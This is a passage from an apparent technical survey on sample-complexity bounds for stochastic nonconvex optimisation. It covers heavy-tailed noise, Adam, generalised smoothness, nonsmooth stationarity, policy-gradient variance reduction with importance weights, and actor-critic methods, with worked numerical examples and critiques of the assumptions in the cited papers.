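The theorem assumes that f is L-smooth and that the p-th moments of the errors in the individual coordinates add up to at most σ^p. If one knows only the p-th moment of the error's Euclidean length, converting it to this assumption introduces a factor of up to √d at p = 1.5, or 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen iterate, and tuning requires knowing L, Δ, σ, p and δ.

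The settings are also far from normal practice. The proof uses the usual β₁ = 0.9 but omits Adam's bias correction, a rescaling that compensates for starting the averages at zero. It also requires β₂ to be within 10⁻¹² of 1, so v averages over at least a trillion steps, whereas the common default of 0.999 averages over about a thousand. The noise term includes a constant of 10^(5p/(p−1)), which is 10¹⁵ at p = 1.5. The theorem therefore establishes the exponent for a version of Adam but gives little indication of how many samples Adam needs in practice.

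### Shared seeds help more when tails are heavy

Variance reduction also works with infinite variance. Under the q-th-moment version of mean-squared smoothness, Fradin and colleagues proved that the optimal sample complexity is of order

(ΔL̄/δ²) · (σ/δ)^(p/(q(p−1))) + (σ/δ)^(p/(p−1)) + ΔL̄/δ².

The lower bound holds for zero-respecting algorithms, and normalised STORM again attains it for q above 1.

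The first term comes from shortening the chain in the same way as with finite variance. When q = 2, the number of links is multiplied by √θ, and each link still takes 1/θ samples. At p = 1.5 in the running example, θ is 0.001, so the chain has about 3 links instead of 100, and the total falls from 100,000 samples to about 3,160. With finite variance, the same assumption reduces the total by only a factor of 10.

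| p | Optimal rate | Same rate in ε = δ² | Normalised SGD, p unknown | Optimal rate with shared seeds, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | δ⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | δ⁻⁴ | δ⁻³ |
| 1.5 | δ⁻⁵ | ε^(−5/2) | δ⁻⁶ | δ^(−7/2) |
| 1.25 | δ⁻⁷ | ε^(−7/2) | δ⁻¹⁰ | δ⁻⁵ |
| 1.1 | δ⁻¹³ | ε^(−13/2) | δ⁻²² | δ⁻¹¹ |

When p < 4/3, the second term in the last column dominates, which means that estimating one gradient accurately takes more samples than all the later updates combined.

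Fradin and colleagues also give a method with a high-probability guarantee. It clips both the fresh noisy gradients and the estimated changes between points. At p = 1.5 and q = 2 its rate is δ⁻⁴, slightly worse than the δ^(−7/2) possible in expectation. They leave open whether the gap is real or comes from the proof.

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

A function such as e^x is not L-smooth for any L, because its curvature grows without limit. But its curvature is always equal to its slope. Measurements from language-model training suggest a similar pattern, in which the curvature is larger where the gradient is larger. A function is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

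‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖)‖x − y‖ whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1/L₁.

Liang and Luo (2026), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic (L₀,L₁)-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, determined the optimal sample complexity for this class:

(L₀Δ/δ² + L₁Δ/δ) · ((σ/δ)^(p/(p−1)) + 1).

The first factor is ΔL/δ² with L = L₀ + L₁δ, the largest curvature allowed where the gradient norm is δ. With L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 10, the L₁δ term doubles the number of steps at δ = 0.1 but adds only 10% at δ = 0.01. For small δ, the exponent is therefore the same as for L-smooth functions.

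Normalised SGD with batches attains this bound. Its step length is η = δ/(4(L₀ + L₁δ)), which is at most 1/(4L₁). Where the gradient is large, the L₁ term in the curvature adds at most about L₁‖∇f‖η²/2 to f per step. This is at most an eighth of the decrease η‖∇f‖ that a step along the true gradient achieves. The constants are large, however. At p = 2, δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the theorem's batch size is about 205,000 samples.

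The lower bound covers all randomised algorithms. Liang and Luo had to replace the usual chain because its curvature can be large where its gradient is small. They found the new construction with help from the AI models ChatGPT-5.5 Sol and ChatGPT-6 Astra.

They also show that it is not enough for each training example's loss to be (L₀, L₁)-smooth. For example, the two losses could be h(y) + cz and h(y) − cz, where h is any L-smooth function and L is arbitrarily large. If c is large enough, both losses have large enough gradients everywhere to satisfy the condition even with a curvature of L. Their average is h, because the linear terms cancel. The constants L₀ and L₁ therefore do not limit the number of samples needed unless one also restricts how much the examples' gradients may differ.

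### Variance that grows with distance

Even simple problems can violate a uniform variance bound. In linear least squares, the gradient of one example's loss is (aᵀx − y)a, where a is the input and y the target. Its error grows in proportion to the distance from the solution, so the variance grows with the square of that distance. Fazla, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance*, study oracles whose variance at x is at most B²‖x − x₀‖² + b², where x₀ is the starting point.

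For L-smooth functions, they prove that every randomised algorithm needs at least a constant times

B²LΔ³/δ⁶ + b²LΔ/δ⁴

noisy gradients in the worst case. If B is positive, the rate worsens from ε⁻² to ε⁻³. Their hard function makes the algorithm descend a long slope before it reaches the chain. A slope of δ can continue for a distance of about Δ/δ before f has fallen by Δ, and at that distance the variance is about B²Δ²/δ². Substituting this for σ² in ΔLσ²/δ⁴ gives the first term. In the running example with B = 1, the slope is 10 units long and the variance at its end is about 100, so the chain takes about a million samples instead of 10,000.

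Mean-squared smoothness lowers the rate only to δ⁻⁴, or ε⁻², compared with δ⁻³ under bounded variance. Estimating a single gradient to within δ at the end of the slope already takes about B²Δ²/δ⁴ samples.

Their method, PASTA, matches both rates, using variance reduction to match the second. It adds a penalty (λ/2)‖x − x₀‖² to f, which pulls the iterates towards x₀ and limits the noise. It approximately minimises the sum, moves the centre of the penalty to the result and repeats.

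### Functions with kinks

Some functions have gradients that jump. The gradient of |x| is −1 or 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so a method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum while the gradient's magnitude stays at 1. In general, even getting near a point with a small gradient can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension.

Goldstein stationarity avoids this problem by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood. A point is (r, δ)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance r has norm at most δ. For |x|, every point less than r from zero qualifies, because the gradients −1 and 1 on the two sides average to zero.

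*The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* proves that, even with exact gradients, zero-respecting algorithms need on the order of ΔG²/(rδ³) gradients to find such a point, where G bounds the gradient norm. Known methods achieve the same rate with noisy gradients. Noise therefore does not worsen the optimal rate, whereas for smooth functions it raises the rate from δ⁻² to δ⁻⁴.

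In the known algorithms, one factor is the number of moves and the other is the number of gradients needed for each move. Moving a distance r in a good direction lowers f by about rδ, so about Δ/(rδ) moves are enough. Finding each direction takes about G²/δ² gradients, because near a kink the gradient at one point may not predict well how the function changes a short distance away. Combining this many gradients also averages out noise of size G. With r = δ = 0.1 and Δ = G = 1, there are about 100 moves with 100 gradients each, or 10,000 gradients in total. The hard function likewise has about Δ/(rδ) blocks of about G²/δ² coordinates each, and an algorithm must open the blocks in order.

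If f is also L-smooth, gradients within distance δ/L of a point differ from the gradient at that point by at most δ. A (δ/L, δ)-Goldstein stationary point then has a gradient norm of at most 2δ, and the bound becomes ΔLG²/δ⁴, the same form as for SGD. When gradients are exact, gradient descent needs only δ⁻² steps because smoothness ensures that the gradient at a point closely approximates the gradients nearby.

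A still weaker notion of stationarity allows gradients from any distance but adds a penalty for distant ones. The optimal rate is then δ^(−7/2), again with or without noise. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, uses this notion to analyse a version of Adam with one step size for all coordinates. For functions with bounded gradients, the analysis gives a rate of only δ^(−13/2), even when the noise has finite variance. Clipping each step to a suitable known length improves the rate to δ^(−7/2).

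## Policy gradient as stochastic gradient ascent

A policy gradient method improves a policy by updating its parameters with θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ηg_k, where g_k is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the return J. This is SGD applied to −J, so the ε⁻² rate follows if J and g_k satisfy the standard conditions. One can derive those conditions from properties of the policy and the rewards, but the constants are enormous.

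### A gradient without a model of the environment

The parameters θ affect the return only by changing how likely each trajectory is, and those probabilities depend on an environment that the agent does not know. A short calculation removes this obstacle. Write J(θ) as the sum of p(τ|θ)R(τ) over all trajectories τ, where R(τ) is the total reward. Since ∇p = p∇log p,

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ)∇log p(τ|θ)].

The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and environment probabilities, which do not. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the environment's terms, leaving the sum of ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) over the trajectory. Each of these vectors is the score of an action, the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely.

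REINFORCE multiplies the sum of the scores by the whole return. However, an action cannot influence rewards that the agent has already collected. The score also averages zero in every state, because the action probabilities always add up to one, so the products of scores with earlier rewards contribute only noise. A refinement called GPOMDP leaves them out and weights each score by the rewards that followed. In expectation, this gives the policy gradient theorem:

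∇J(θ) = Σ_t γ^t E[Q^π(s_t, a_t)∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)].

Suppose a problem has one state, two actions and episodes of a single transition. Action A gives reward 1, action B gives reward 0, and the policy picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The score is 1 − p for A and −p for B. At p = 0.5, an episode with A gives the gradient estimate 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an episode with B gives 0. The estimate has mean 0.25, which equals the true derivative, and variance 0.0625.

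Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the derivative at 0.25 and changes the two estimates to 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 10 × (−0.5) = −5. Their average still equals the derivative, but their variance rises to 27.6. Reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 takes 7 episodes with the original rewards and 2,757 with the shifted ones.

Subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the action, can remove much of this noise without introducing bias. With the policy's average reward of 10.5 as the baseline, both actions give exactly 0.25, though the noise vanishes only because p = 0.5. In longer problems, the usual baseline is the value v^π(s). The agent has to learn this value, which is one reason to add a critic.

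### Smoothness, bias and variance

In the second derivative of J, the reward at time t appears multiplied by two kinds of terms: products of the scores up to that time, and second derivatives of log π. Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021), in *A General Sample Complexity Analysis of Vanilla Policy Gradient*, assume that in every state the expected squared score is at most G² and the expected size of the second derivative is at most F. Scores at different times are uncorrelated, so the multiplier has an expected size of at most (t + 1)(G² + F). Discounting and summing over t gives

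L = R_max(G² + F)/(1 − γ)²

for rewards between −R_max and R_max.

For tabular softmax policies, G² and F are at most 1, so L is at most 20,000 when R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. Kumar and colleagues use the constant 8/(1 − γ)³ from earlier work by Mei and others, which is 8,000,000 for the same γ. Both are valid upper bounds, but the smaller one allows a step size 400 times as large.

A discounted task has no natural end, so stopping after H transitions can introduce bias by discarding later rewards worth up to γ^H R_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, keeping this loss below 0.01 takes 917 transitions. Yuan and colleagues accept the remaining bias because H needs to grow only like log(1/ε).

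The random stopping rule of Paczolay and colleagues has no such bias, because an episode includes the reward at time t with probability γ^t, which on average has the same effect as discounting.

Under this rule, Paczolay and colleagues bound the variance of the GPOMDP estimate by

σ² = 8G²R_max²/(1 − γ)³.

The H³ factor comes from the length of the episode. In an episode of H transitions, GPOMDP multiplies each of the H rewards by a sum of up to H scores. Because the scores are uncorrelated, that sum is typically only of size G√H. The estimate adds H of these products, so it is of order H^(3/2) and its square is of order H³.

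### What the exponent hides

With separate episodes, the error in each gradient estimate has mean zero given the past, and the SGD proof applies unchanged. About ΔLσ²/ε² trajectories are enough to reach an ε-stationary policy. Such a policy can still be poor. In the two-action example, a policy that picks the worse action 99% of the time has a squared derivative of about 0.0001.

Every constant in the bound grows with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ):

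| Quantity | Power of 1/(1 − γ) | Bound at γ = 0.99, with R_max = G = F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gap Δ | 1 | 200 |
| Smoothness L | 2 | 20,000 |
| Variance σ² | 3 | 8,000,000 |
| Average transitions per trajectory | 1 | 100 |
| Total transitions, 8ΔLσ²/ε² trajectories | 7 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶/ε² |

Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the total by 100, whereas raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten million. No one could run 10¹⁶ transitions of most tasks, so the bound is useful for its rate and not as a forecast. Yuan and colleagues treat Δ as a constant, which removes one power and leaves (1 − γ)⁻⁵ε⁻² trajectories or (1 − γ)⁻⁶ε⁻² transitions. (Their ε is δ here, so they write ε⁻⁴.)

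Their main theorem also covers noise that is not uniformly bounded. It requires only that

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(J* − J(θ)) + B‖∇J(θ)‖² + C,

where J* is the best achievable return and A, B and C are non-negative constants. Bounded variance is the case A = 0, B = 1, C = σ². The A term allows noisier estimates for worse policies. It can make the function gap grow by a factor of up to 1 + ALη² per step, but with η of order 1/√N this adds up to only a constant factor over N steps. The ε⁻² rate therefore survives, even with one trajectory per update.

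Xu, Wang and Liang (2020), in *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, quote (1 − γ)⁻⁵ε⁻² as the best known sample complexity of policy gradient and use it as a benchmark for actor-critic methods. The bound comes from Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling*. Their algorithm updates the policy from one state and action at a time, taken from a continuing trajectory that jumps back to a starting state with probability 1 − γ. It estimates Q^π for that state and action from a separate simulated rollout.

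Successive states are correlated, so the gradient estimate is biased given the past. Xiong and colleagues control the bias by taking short steps, so that the policy barely changes in the time the trajectory takes to mix. The average squared gradient then falls like 1/((1 − γ)²√T) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Bringing it down to ε therefore takes about (1 − γ)⁻⁴ε⁻² steps. Each step uses a rollout of about 1/(1 − γ) transitions, so the total is about (1 − γ)⁻⁵ε⁻² transitions. They obtain the same dependence on T for AMSGrad, provided that no coordinate of the first gradient estimate is too close to zero.

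Much of the fifth power comes from the particular estimator and proof, though Xu and colleagues attribute it to the cost and variance of rollouts. They multiply the return by 1 − γ, which scales squared gradients by (1 − γ)². (Xiong and colleagues omit this factor from the return, but they sample states from a normalised distribution, which scales the gradient in the same way.) On this scale, the total in the table, which also relies on rollouts, becomes (1 − γ)⁻³ε⁻² transitions. This is lower than the benchmark by two powers of 1/(1 − γ), or a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. An earlier analysis of a similar algorithm, which Xiong and colleagues cite, had a rate equivalent to (1 − γ)⁻¹⁴ε⁻² steps. Such differences in the powers of 1 − γ are therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is faster.

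### One trajectory for two policies

SPIDER and STORM improve the ε⁻² rate to ε^(−3/2) by computing gradients at two parameter values on the same random sample, such as one training example. A trajectory cannot be reused this way as easily, because a different policy would have chosen different actions and reached different states.

Importance weights correct for this. Suppose a trajectory comes from the current policy θ and the algorithm also needs a gradient estimate for the previous policy θ′. It computes the estimate as if θ′ had produced the trajectory, then multiplies the result by

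ω = p(τ|θ′)/p(τ|θ) = Π_t π_θ′(a_t|s_t)/π_θ(a_t|s_t).

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the agent can compute ω, and the weighted estimate is unbiased.

In the two-action example with rewards 1 and 0, if the last update changed p from 0.6 to 0.5, an episode with A has a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The estimate for the old policy is then 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the estimate for the current policy is 0.5, a difference of 0.02. For an episode with B, both estimates are zero. The average difference is 0.01, which equals the true change in the derivative from 0.24 to 0.25. The variance of the difference is 0.0001, compared with about 0.1 if the two estimates came from separate episodes.

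Papini and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 with SVRPG, but their analysis gave only ε⁻². In 2019, *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* lowered the bound for the same algorithm to ε^(−5/3). The paper showed that the variance of the weights shrinks as the two policies get closer, so short updates need fewer trajectories. SRVR-PG, a counterpart of SPIDER, then reached ε^(−3/2), and STORM-PG and PAGE-PG matched it. Paczolay and colleagues reported that the improvements over REINFORCE in experiments were modest.

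### When the weights have infinite variance

These proofs assume that a single constant bounds the variance of ω for every pair of policies in the class. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method*, call the assumption uncheckable, and it fails for very simple policies. In the two-action example, suppose the data come from a policy that picks A with probability 0.001, while the other policy picks A with probability 0.5. The weight of A is then 500 and the variance is about 249. As the first probability approaches zero, the variance grows without limit.

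Paczolay and colleagues give an example with Gaussian policies, which are common in robotics and other tasks with continuous actions. If the target policy's standard deviation is at least √2 times that of the policy that produced the data, the variance of the weight is infinite after a single action. Smaller differences compound over a trajectory. A standard deviation that is 10% larger gives a variance of 0.023 for one action but 8.5 for a hundred. At 20%, the variance after a hundred actions is about 47,000.

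An algorithm mostly compares successive policies, which are close together if its updates are short. Zhang and colleagues truncate the gradient to limit how far one update can move the policy. They keep the ε^(−3/2) rate up to logarithmic factors without assuming anything about the weights, but their proof is specific to softmax policies.

DEF-PG, the method of Paczolay and colleagues, instead changes which policy produces the data. The previous policy is still available, so the agent can flip a coin before each episode and run either the current or the previous one. The weight for the current policy becomes

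p(τ|θ)/(½p(τ|θ) + ½p(τ|θ′)),

which can never exceed 2, and the same holds for the previous policy. They prove that the mean squared difference between the two weighted gradient estimates is at most a constant times ‖θ − θ′‖². Mean-squared smoothness is therefore a consequence of the sampling scheme and needs no separate assumption about the weights. For a fixed Δ, their constants lead to (1 − γ)⁻⁴ε^(−3/2) trajectories, an improvement on plain policy gradient in both factors.

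The proof still requires scores to be bounded for every action. Softmax policies can satisfy this, but Gaussian policies generally do not, because rare extreme actions have arbitrarily large scores. DEF-PG's guarantee therefore excludes the policies that Paczolay and colleagues use to show that the older assumption is unrealistic.

Other methods avoid importance weights. HAPG and SHARP estimate the change in the gradient from second derivatives and also reach ε^(−3/2). *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) uses only first derivatives. Its method runs the policy at a point ahead of the current parameters, similar to Cutkosky and Mehta's method for general functions, and attains the same ε^(−7/4).

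### Reusing all past trajectories

Variance-reduced methods reuse an old gradient estimate but discard the trajectories behind it. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, keep the trajectories and reweight all of them for the current policy at every step. With N new trajectories per step, the squared error at step k is of order Dd/(kN), up to logarithms, where d is the number of policy parameters and D − 1 bounds the variance of the weights. The factor d appears because they measure the gradient error by its Euclidean length. The average error over K steps then falls like 1/K even with a fixed N, so about 1/ε steps are enough, and the total number of trajectories grows like d/ε.

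Old trajectories create a bias that importance weights alone do not remove, because the current policy depends on those trajectories. A trajectory whose return was unusually high by chance pulls the policy towards the actions it contains, so it is no longer a fair sample for judging that policy. Montenegro and colleagues handle this by bounding the error at all nearby policies at once, which changes the bound only by constants and logarithms. They also cap the weights, which introduces a small additional bias.

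The result still assumes that the weights have bounded variance for every pair of policies. Under that assumption, much the same argument implies that about Dd/ε trajectories from the starting policy would give accurate gradients throughout the region the algorithm explores, without new data. The ε⁻¹ rate therefore depends as much on the assumption as on the algorithm. In experiments, a practical variant that gives less weight to data from dissimilar policies outperformed variance-reduced methods even when it reused only some of the past trajectories.

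| Method | Main restriction | Trajectories for an ε-stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, GPOMDP | Bounded mean squared scores | ε⁻² |
| SVRPG | Bounded weight variance | ε^(−5/3) |
| SRVR-PG, STORM-PG, PAGE-PG | Bounded weight variance | ε^(−3/2) |
| Truncated updates (Zhang and colleagues) | Softmax policies | ε^(−3/2) |
| DEF-PG | Scores bounded for every action | ε^(−3/2) |
| HAPG, SHARP | Second derivatives of the policy | ε^(−3/2) |
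| Full trajectory reuse (Montenegro and colleagues) | Bounded weight variance, extra factor d | ε⁻¹ |

The ε⁻¹ rate does not contradict the ε^(−3/2) lower bound for mean-squared smooth problems. The hard function used to prove that bound has about ε^(−1/2) links and needs at least one dimension for each, so the dimension d is at least about ε^(−1/2) and d/ε is at least about ε^(−3/2).

It is also unclear how far the lower bounds for SGD apply to reinforcement learning. Paczolay and colleagues prove lower bounds of ε⁻² for feedback from one policy at a time and ε^(−3/2) for feedback from two policies with shared randomness. They embed the hard functions of Arjevani and colleagues in a decision process with a Gaussian policy whose mean is a random loss f(θ, Z). If the policy's action exceeds the mean by ξ, the reward is ξ and the score is ξ∇f(θ, Z), so dividing the score by the reward gives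 exactly one stochastic gradient. A second reward equals the average loss, which makes the return equal to the hard function.

This construction hides states and actions from the learner and lets the rewards depend directly on θ. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the learner sees the states and actions, and the rewards depend only on them. It is still open whether policy gradient methods need ε⁻² or ε^(−3/2) trajectories in that setting.

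## Actor-critic methods that slow the actor to keep the critic accurate

An actor-critic method replaces the rollouts of policy gradient methods with a learned value function. Each gradient estimate then needs only one transition, but it is biased while the critic is inaccurate. The first sample complexity bounds for actor-critic methods were far worse than SGD's ε⁻², but between 2019 and 2020 the bounds improved from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻², up to a logarithmic factor. All these methods limit the bias by slowing the actor. Some keep the actor fixed while the critic takes many steps, and others update both together but use smaller steps for the actor.

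### How the critic's error enters the SGD bound

Most of the analyses use a critic that estimates state values instead of Q-values, V̂(s) = φ(s)ᵀω. After a transition from s to s′, the algorithm computes the TD error

u = R(s, a) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

and uses it in both updates:

ω ← ω + αuφ(s),

θ ← θ + βu∇log π_θ(a|s).

The actor makes the action more likely if u is positive and less likely if u is negative. If V̂ were exact, the mean of u for a given state and action would be the advantage, and the actor would follow the policy gradient on average. When states at time t have weight γ^t, the average update is the gradient of (1 − γ)J. From here on, J includes the factor 1 − γ, as in the bounds of Xu and colleagues.

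Critic errors bias the actor's update only when the error in V̂(s′) differs between the states that different actions lead to. An error in V̂(s) has the same effect as a different baseline, so it only adds noise. A critic that overestimates every state's value by 10 leaves the actor's average update unchanged.

To see what the bias does to the SGD bound, split the actor's gradient estimate into g_k = ∇J(θ_k) + b_k + n_k. Here b_k is the bias given everything that happened before step k, and n_k is noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². Write m_k = ∇J(θ_k) + b_k for the mean of g_k. For β ≤ 1/L, smoothness gives an expected increase in J of at least

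β⟨∇J(θ_k), m_k⟩ − (β/2)‖m_k‖² − Lβ²σ²/2.

The first two terms equal (β/2)(‖∇J(θ_k)‖² − ‖b_k‖²), because 2⟨x, m⟩ − ‖m‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖x − m‖² for any two vectors. Summing over N steps and rearranging as before,

(1/N) Σ E‖∇J(θ_k)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(βN) + Lβσ² + (1/N) Σ E‖b_k‖².

This is the SGD bound plus the average squared bias. A smaller step size reduces the noise term but does nothing about the bias.

Let ω*_k be the weights to which TD learning would converge if the policy stayed at θ_k. If features and scores have length at most 1, then

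‖b_k‖² ≤ 2‖ω_k − ω*_k‖² + 2ζ,

where ζ is the critic approximation error, the mean squared error that remains at ω*_k because the features cannot represent the true values. More data cannot reduce ζ, so every bound of this kind guarantees a squared gradient of ε plus a multiple of ζ. The rest of the critic's error does shrink with data. Its mean square has to fall to about ε, and the total sample complexity depends on what that takes.

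### The first bound, ε⁻⁴

Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first convergence rate for actor-critic methods with policy gradient updates. Their method runs about k critic steps before the k-th actor update. The critic learns from independent samples from the policy's long-run distribution, and its features can represent the true values exactly.

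Their inequality is looser than the one above because it bounds the inner product of the gradient and the bias by a constant times ‖ω_k − ω*_k‖. The critic's error therefore has to fall to ε, and its square to ε², which takes TD learning about ε⁻² samples. The actor uses one gradient estimate per update, so it needs about ε⁻² updates, like SGD. The critic steps then add up to 1 + 2 + … + ε⁻², or about ε⁻⁴/2. At ε = 0.01, with constants set to one, that is 10,000 actor updates and 50 million critic steps.

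The rates in Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro's summary table count only actor updates. The rate for finite state and action spaces is ε⁻², which appears to match SGD. For two critics based on gradient TD, a variant of TD learning, the rates are ε⁻³ and ε^(−5/2). Olshevsky and Gharesifard list these last two figures as sample complexities, apparently from this paper. With k critic steps at the kth actor update, those rates correspond to ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁵ critic steps.

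Qiu and colleagues studied a similar method in 2019. According to the review *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020), they treated it as a bilevel problem, in which the actor optimises the policy and the critic solves an inner estimation problem from scratch at every iteration. The actor again receives independent samples. Later papers give different rates for the method. Xu and colleagues list ε⁻³log²(1/ε), while *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) computes ε⁻⁴, from ε⁻² critic steps for each of ε⁻² actor steps.

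Under the inequality with the squared bias, the critic's mean squared error has to reach only ε, which takes about 1/ε samples per actor step. With ε⁻² actor steps, the total can therefore be ε⁻³ samples, up to logarithms.

### Fewer actor steps, larger batches

Xu and colleagues removed the remaining factor of 1/ε by using a batch of transitions for each actor update. Batching reduces the total number of samples in a nested-loop method because the actor takes fewer steps, and each step requires a new critic fit. For plain SGD, batching leaves the total unchanged.

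With a batch of about 1/ε transitions, the variance of the actor's gradient estimate is about ε. The actor can then use a constant step size, 1/(4L) in their theorem, and about 1/ε steps are enough.

**The critic fit.** While the policy is fixed, the average TD update is a linear function of the weights, A(ω − ω*), with

A = E[φ(s)(γφ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ].

If no feature is redundant, there is a λ > 0 such that xᵀAx ≤ −λ‖x‖² for every vector x. Each update with a small step size α therefore multiplies the distance to ω* by about 1 − λα on average. If each update uses M transitions, noise leaves a mean squared error of order 1/M. The critic needs about log(1/ε) updates to shrink the error from its starting weights and about 1/ε transitions per update to limit the noise, for a total of about (1/ε)log(1/ε) transitions.

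Putting the parts together gives

(1/ε) · [1/ε + (1/ε)log(1/ε)],

which is of order ε⁻²log(1/ε). Olshevsky and Gharesifard credit this as the first actor-critic bound to attain ε⁻².

At ε = 0.01 with all constants set to one, there are 100 actor steps. Each uses 100 transitions for the actor and five critic rounds of 100 transitions, since log(100) is about 4.6. The total is 60,000 transitions, of which the critic uses 50,000. The table shows what happens with other actor batches:

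| Actor batch | Actor steps | Transitions per actor step, including the critic's 500 | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 501 | 5,010,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 510 | 510,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 150,000 |

The real constants are much larger. For example, the proof asks for a critic error of at most ε/108, not ε.

Earlier nested-loop analyses assumed independent samples for the actor, the critic or both. Xu and colleagues allow each batch to come from consecutive transitions, which are correlated. They assume that, under every policy, the gap between the state's distribution and its long-run limit shrinks by a factor of ρ per transition, for some ρ below 1. A batch of B correlated transitions is then about as informative as (1 − ρ)B independent ones, up to a constant. At ρ = 0.9, batches have to be about ten times as large as with independent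 samples, but the exponent of ε stays the same.

The sampling scheme restarts the actor's trajectory with probability 1 − γ after each transition, as does the policy gradient method of Xiong and colleagues. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* objects that such a method does not run on a single trajectory, because the environment must allow resets. The pseudocode of Xu and colleagues computes the actor's TD error from the state after a possible reset. On average, the true next state's value then has weight γ² instead of γ, which creates a bias that more data cannot remove. Using the state before the reset would remove the bias.

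### The claimed advantage over policy gradient

Xu and colleagues state their bound as (1 − γ)⁻²ε⁻²log(1/ε) transitions and compare it with their policy gradient benchmark of (1 − γ)⁻⁵ε⁻². The benchmark is larger by a factor of (1 − γ)⁻³/log(1/ε), or about 200,000 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

This comparison treats λ as independent of γ, although it usually depends on γ. Suppose the features can represent a constant function, as a table with one entry per state can. Then some vector x satisfies φ(s)ᵀx = 1 for every state, and xᵀAx = −(1 − γ). Since the features have length at most 1, x has length at least 1, so λ is at most 1 − γ. *A Two-Timescale Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (2020) likewise has a factor of 1 − γ in the corresponding constant for its critic.

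A small λ makes the critic slow. In the detailed theorem of Xu and colleagues, the number of critic rounds and the batch size each grow like λ⁻². Olshevsky and Gharesifard give the overall dependence as μ⁻³ε⁻², where μ is a condition number of the critic that plays the same role as λ. If μ is proportional to 1 − γ, even this cubic dependence cancels the entire claimed gain and returns the bound to (1 − γ)⁻⁵ε⁻².

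The benchmark is also loose, since the standard SGD argument already gives (1 − γ)⁻³ε⁻² for policy gradient. These bounds do not show that actor-critic methods need fewer samples than policy gradient, although a critic may reduce variance a great deal in practice.

### A dispute over error floors

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* raises a more basic objection to some bounds by Xu, Wang and Liang. Suppose a method's error after T steps is at most 1/T + 0.01, where the 0.01 is a floor that no amount of data removes. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

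1/T ≤ 50/T² + 0.005,

so the error is also at most 50/T² + 0.015. The new bound seems to show faster convergence, but it is never smaller than the old one. It has only exchanged a better exponent for a higher floor. Repeating the trick with higher powers gives any exponent one likes, which makes a sample complexity meaningless if the floor may grow by a constant factor.

According to the paper, a regularisation parameter plays this role in two results by Xu, Wang and Liang. The first is their bound for natural actor-critic, a variant with a different actor update. The second is in a separate two-timescale paper, which reports ε^(−5/2) for actor-critic.

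The ε⁻²log(1/ε) bound for ordinary actor-critic does not rely on the trick, and Olshevsky and Gharesifard also conclude that the criticism does not seem to apply to it. The theorem has no adjustable parameter that could trade speed against accuracy, because ζ has a fixed coefficient and does not appear in the terms that shrink with data. The bound still includes a floor, so ε⁻² is the number of samples needed to get within ε of that floor.

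Another objection, raised in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, is that in tabular problems the usual assumptions force the actor to keep exploring, with every action's probability above a fixed positive level. The optimal policy is often deterministic, so an actor that approaches it would eventually violate these assumptions. Softmax policies avoid part of this problem because their scores stay bounded even when a probability approaches zero. But the proofs also need a single λ that works for all policies, and λ approaches zero if the policy stops visiting states that the critic has to evaluate.

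### Two timescales

Nested-loop methods leave the actor unchanged most of the time. In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed the classic version, in which actor and critic both update after every transition. The algorithm runs on one continuing trajectory without resets and never restarts the critic. The actor's step size shrinks faster than the critic's, so the policy changes more and more slowly relative to the critic.

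Their objective is the long-run average reward per transition instead of the discounted return. The algorithm keeps a running estimate r̄ of this average, and the TD error becomes u = R(s, a) − r̄ + V̂(s′) − V̂(s). There is no discount factor, so a critic whose features can represent a constant function would have λ = 0. The analysis therefore excludes such critics, including a table with one entry per state.

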